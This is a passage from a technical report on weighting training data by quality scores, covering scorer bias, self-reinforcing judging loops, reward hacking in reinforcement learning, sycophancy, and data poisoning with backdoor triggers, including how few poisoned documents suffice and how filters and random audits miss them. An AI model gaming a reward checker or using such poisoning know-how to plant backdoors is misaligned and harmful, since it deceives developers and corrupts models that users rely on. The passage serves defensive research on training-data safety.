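A developer could reduce the risk that the model learns to produce a labelled bad behaviour by combining the label with a loss weight of zero on the behaviour. The model would still read the episode as context and learn to predict the label or criticism that follows, but no gradient would train it to produce the behaviour. The same method would suit a false claim followed by a correction.

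## What happens when scores are wrong or manipulated

Scoring errors can be random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to an example's content, so over many examples they favour no particular answer and mostly just waste data. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the example, such as its style, length or source, so the model learns the scorer's bias.

Suppose a broken scorer gives a random half of 100,000 examples a score of 1 and the rest 0.2. The weighted gradient still points in the right direction on average, but it is noisier. The effective sample size is 60,000²/52,000, or about 69,000, so the bad scores add as much noise as losing 31% of the data would. In the Burmese speech experiments, shuffled scores likewise did about as well as a uniform weight with the same average.

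Suppose a dataset contains ten answers to one question. Six are correct but clumsily written, and four make the same mistake in fluent prose. The scorer rates fluent writing higher, so it gives each correct answer 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.9.

| Treatment | Probability of the right answer after training |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| The same scores, assigned at random | about 0.60 |
| Scores that favour fluency, used as weights | 0.40 |
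| Only answers that score above 0.5 | 0.00 |

If six training records give the right answer to a question and four give the same wrong answer, a model trained with equal weights learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.60. If the right records each have a score of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.9, weighting by score lowers that probability to (6 × 0.4)/(6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9) = 0.40, so the wrong answer becomes the most likely one. Longer training doesn't help, because the records conflict. Weighting makes the right answer less likely whenever the wrong answers to a question have a higher average score than the right ones.

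A check of the whole dataset can miss this mistake. If the scorer gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.4 to wrong ones on most questions, but swaps those scores on a tenth of them, right answers still average 0.85 overall and wrong ones 0.45. The scorer looks good, yet weighting still reverses the answers to a tenth of the questions.

### Biases in real scorers

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that language models that grade code give too much credit for tidy structure, conventional names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. A model gave one codebase 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. Reward models and language models that judge ordinary answers have similar biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and disagreed with human preferences on vague or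 jargon-filled answers more than half the time.

Developers also use small classifiers to score web pages before pretraining. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in an encyclopedic style without changing the information. All three classifiers tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. On a 0-to-5 scale, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for the most stable classifier and from 1.17 to 1.60 for the least stable. Between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The rewriting may have changed some content too, so the figures are approximate.

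Some of the bias came from the language model whose ratings the classifiers were trained to copy. On 100 pages, its ratings averaged 0.77 points higher than human annotators' ratings. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A classifier can also pick up a bias from its examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the high-quality examples were shorter than the ordinary ones, and the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality. Taking the long texts out of the high-quality set didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the two sets.

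In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit a systematic error, as the model rewarded for writing "python" did. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* and tried other errors in the same arithmetic checker. When the checker always rejected right answers in a certain format, the error only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

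When the checker accepted near misses, the model learned to produce them, and within about 50 steps the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then got the same reward, so learning stalled. In the "python" case, accuracy collapsed because the model stopped working through the sums and wrote code followed by an arbitrary number. Another pattern of errors also caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version of that pattern, with strictly more errors, only stalled learning.

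A scorer's accuracy can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that detected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. If a developer filtered training data with this verifier, the model would lose about half of the correct examples for the problems it most needed to learn.

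### When a model scores its successor's training data

A bias can grow if a model's judgements set the weights for its successor, which then scores the data for the next model. Suppose each model reproduces the mix of behaviour in its weighted training data, then generates the data for the next round. In each generation, the odds of a fault change by the ratio

(average score of faulty outputs) / (average score of the other outputs)

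If 10% of outputs have a fault and the scorer gives those outputs 1.5 times the average score of the rest, the fault appears in 46% of outputs after five generations. If the scorer gives them two thirds of that average instead, the share falls to 1.4%. In the first case, keeping some original data limits the growth, and the share levels off at about 23% when half of each generation's data comes from the original dataset.

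In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) proved a similar result for a system that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Selection makes a fault more common if answers with the fault tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. The effect grows with the number of answers generated.

Models tend to favour their own work. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), all eleven models tested gave their own conversations higher scores than each judge's generosity and each model's quality would predict. The average advantage was 2.6 points, and the weakest model had the largest, at 12.9. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this preference increases when models train on rewards they give themselves.

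In experiments, the loop doesn't always make things worse. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself to 108 models with deliberately induced faults. The best methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and broad misbehaviour in about 75%. But every method usually increased sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Much of the improvement in the other faults came from training on the model's own outputs, even when no score had selected them, so these results are weaker evidence about scores than the proof is.

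Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. No score favoured the trait. The trait usually stayed the same or faded, and it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents. This fits the formula, since equal scores leave the odds unchanged.

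The trait did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO to train each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. That preference acts like a score in favour of the trait. Restarting each round from the original model, instead of continuing from the latest one, mostly stopped the growth. A developer can also break the feedback loop by bringing in outside answers. *Trust Functions* did this in its chain of students, using known chess solutions to train new scorers.

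### What a low weight limits

Some contributors want high scores because they are paid per example, or because they want to promote something or sabotage the model. If the developer can't stop them from manipulating scores, a low weight at least limits how far one example can move the model in one update. With plain gradient descent, that limit is η · c · G/B, where η is the learning rate, c is the example's weight, G is the maximum length allowed for each example's gradient before weighting, and B is the number of examples in the batch.

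A low reliability score reduces the weight of each example, but it doesn't limit how many examples a source submits or how often training repeats them. At a score of 0.01, 10,000 examples have the same total weight as 100 fully trusted ones. A network that can fit all its data may also eventually learn the doubtful examples, however small their weight.

With Adam, a low score can fail to limit even a single update. Some parameters, such as those that represent a rare word, get almost all their gradient from the few texts that contain the word. If those texts all have a score of 0.01, Adam cancels the score, just as it cancels a uniform default, and these parameters move nearly as fast as they would at full weight.

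A developer could limit the total weight of each source instead, but needs to know which examples come from the same source.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding training examples to give a model behaviour that its developer doesn't want. One form is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data it takes to create one. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger.

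Planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. The backdoor worked in all the models with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A scorer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety. If a scorer catches 99% of poisoned documents and misses the rest at random, an attacker needs 25,000 documents, still only about 0.016% of the largest model's training data, for 250 to get through. If the scorer consistently misses a certain kind of poisoned document, the attacker may need no more documents than if there were no scorer.

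The harm from other kinds of bad data depends more on their share of the training set. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples and found that broad misbehaviour appeared only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold between 25% and 75%. Weights are more likely to help here, because modestly reducing the bad data's influence could bring it below the threshold. An internal feature linked to the misbehaviour became active at 5% bad data, a level at which tests of the model's answers showed no problem.

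Checking examples one at a time can also miss what they teach together. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model learned from a misaligned teacher's guidance on the student's own outputs. A judge removed the 15% to 20% of outputs that scored too low for alignment or coherence. The student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Two other models gave similar results. Harmful data can also pass a check if it is written to do so. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data that had passed a safety monitor could still make a small research model misaligned.

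Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where adding clean data made poisoned data more effective. In a harmless demonstration, the hidden behaviour was answering in German when a trigger was present. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. In a test with harmful behaviour, mixing in clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under an ordinary prompt.

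Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned set, so nothing in that set links the behaviour to the trigger rather than the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so only the trigger can account for the behaviour. The same contrast helps reliability tags work.

The same poisoned examples had no visible effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. A score attached to one example can't account for this difference, and the clean examples deserve their high scores. With 30,000 examples in total, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. Giving a poisoned set a low weight might therefore act like diluting it with clean examples and make the effect stronger, although Clarke and colleagues didn't test weights. Testing a model trained on the actual mixture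 is safer than testing each source separately.

### Learning when most of the data is untrusted

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can guarantee when only a fraction α of the data is genuine and the learner doesn't know which records those are. The rest can be anything, including data chosen by an adversary who has seen the genuine records.

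Suppose half of a dataset is honest measurements around 10, and the other half is false measurements around 50 with the same spread, added by an adversary. Nothing in the data shows which group is real, and the overall average, 30, is wrong in either case. If only a third of the data were honest, the adversary could add two false groups. A learner can't reliably give one correct answer here, but it can give a short list that includes a good one. Computer scientists call this list-decodable learning.

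For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues proved that a list of about 1/α answers is enough. If the honest data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at least one answer is within a constant multiple of

σ · √(log(2/α)/α)

of the truth. At α = 0.1, that means about ten candidates and an error of around 5.5σ times the constant. When at least 51% of the data is honest, one answer is enough.

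The bound doesn't get worse as the number of measured quantities grows, even though a typical honest record with 10,000 quantities can be 100σ from the average. The guarantee is possible because false data that resembles the honest data can't shift the result much, and false data that differs a lot forms a separate group. The algorithm gives every record its own estimate, keeps the estimates close together and removes records that pull them too far apart.

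A small set of verified records is then enough to choose a candidate from the list. In the example, one checked measurement of 12 makes 10 far more plausible than 50. Choosing among m candidates generally takes on the order of log(m) verified records. A score calculated only from the untrusted data can't settle the choice, just as one based only on observed rewards can't reveal a broken sensor.

These theorems don't cover neural networks, because they assume convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Even for a simple linear classifier, the guarantee is so weak that a model that always answers "50%" satisfies it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only lists of rough estimates, so the one chosen with trusted data was rough too. It also says that how best to combine data of different quality is an open question.

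### Scores based on provenance

A developer can score the source of an example as well as its content. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, proposed the weight

w = q · v · r · T

where q measures how well the example's gradient agrees with those of other examples, v how well someone has verified the data, r the contributor's track record and T how recent the data is. They suggest a v of 0.80 to 0.90 for peer-reviewed data and 0.20 to 0.30 for data that only the contributor vouches for. Newcomers start with an r of 0.30 to 0.50. A peer-reviewed record from an established contributor might get v · r = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, while an unverified newcomer gets 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. These products aren't probabilities, and they give a newcomer's correct record very little weight.

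Zahn and colleagues tested the idea on five small datasets, using a small neural network. They corrupted 30% of the data, mostly by changing labels, and kept the 70% of records with the highest weights. Their recommended method rescales the gradient and provenance signals and then averages them, because multiplying them amplifies noise. The table shows test error on the three largest datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Equal weights | Gradient agreement only | With provenance |
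|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,797 | 27.3% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Covertype | 20,000 | 29.3% | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Adult Census | 32,561 | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.3% |

The researchers simulated the provenance in these tests and usually gave bad records worse credentials. The results therefore show how useful good credentials would be, but don't test how good real ones are. On the smallest dataset, multiplying the signals helped only when the correlation between credentials and quality was above about 0.5. With no correlation, the error was 85% higher than with gradient agreement alone. When many attackers had better credentials than honest contributors, even the recommended method raised the error by an average of 14% on two datasets.

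Zahn and colleagues therefore add a rule that ignores provenance when it correlates poorly with gradient agreement. They say this version is never worse than the best available baseline, but they prove only that it matches equal weights when all credentials are good, and gradient agreement alone when the two signals disagree. On Covertype, gradient agreement alone did worse than equal weights, so falling back on it wouldn't have been safe.

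A strong argument for using provenance is that a source's examples can be judged together. In a test with ten contributors and 40% bad data, scoring single examples reduced error by 57.5% when the false labels were obvious, and scoring contributors reduced it by 74.3%. When the false labels were plausible mistakes, scoring single examples reduced error by 16.7%, and scoring contributors reduced it by 87.8%. Weak signs of bad data are easier to detect when averaged over about 180 records from one contributor. But the same averaging would hide a few hundred poisoned documents from a source with millions of good ones.

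### Random audits

A developer can discourage bad data by checking some of it at random and penalizing the errors found. Suppose guessing saves an annotator one cent of effort per answer, half the guesses are wrong, and the developer checks 2% of answers. The penalty per error found must then be above $1 to make guessing unprofitable, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 is one cent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses questions with known answers as checks and models how the company's payment terms affect the annotator's effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checks by experts with checks of whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers. Self-agreement checks are cheaper but can't detect an annotator who is consistently wrong.

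In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed that a manager can find good items even when most raters are dishonest and work together. Reliable raters agree with one another, so they form a large group. If they make up a share α of all raters, at most 1/α separate groups can be that size, and the manager can tell which one to trust by rating random items. Without those ratings, dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern but attach it to the wrong items.

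The number of checks the manager needs doesn't grow with the dataset. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and the tolerated loss of quality is 0.2, the formula gives about 150 checks, leaving out an unknown constant. But it also requires about 10,000 ratings from each rater, which Steinhardt and colleagues say is probably more than necessary.

Random audits are poor at finding rare poisoned documents. Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. An audit of 1,000 random documents has about a 0.1% chance of including a poisoned one. Raising that chance to 92% would require checking 2.6 million documents, or 1% of the corpus. Checking suspicious documents first would find more if the suspicions were accurate, but a sample chosen that way can't provide the default score.

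### Scorers independent of the source

A scorer shouldn't share the biases of whoever produced the data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on models trained on data from a model related to the judge. By the paper's measure, favouritism averaged 8.9% when the data came from the same model series as the judge, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family.

Using more judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

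n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At the overall average of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8 votes.

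Adding a different kind of checker can help more than adding another model. Gupta and Joshi report that on a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right and the two checkers err independently, an answer should score 1 if the rule-based checker accepts it, 0.21 if only the language model does, and 0.02 if both reject it.
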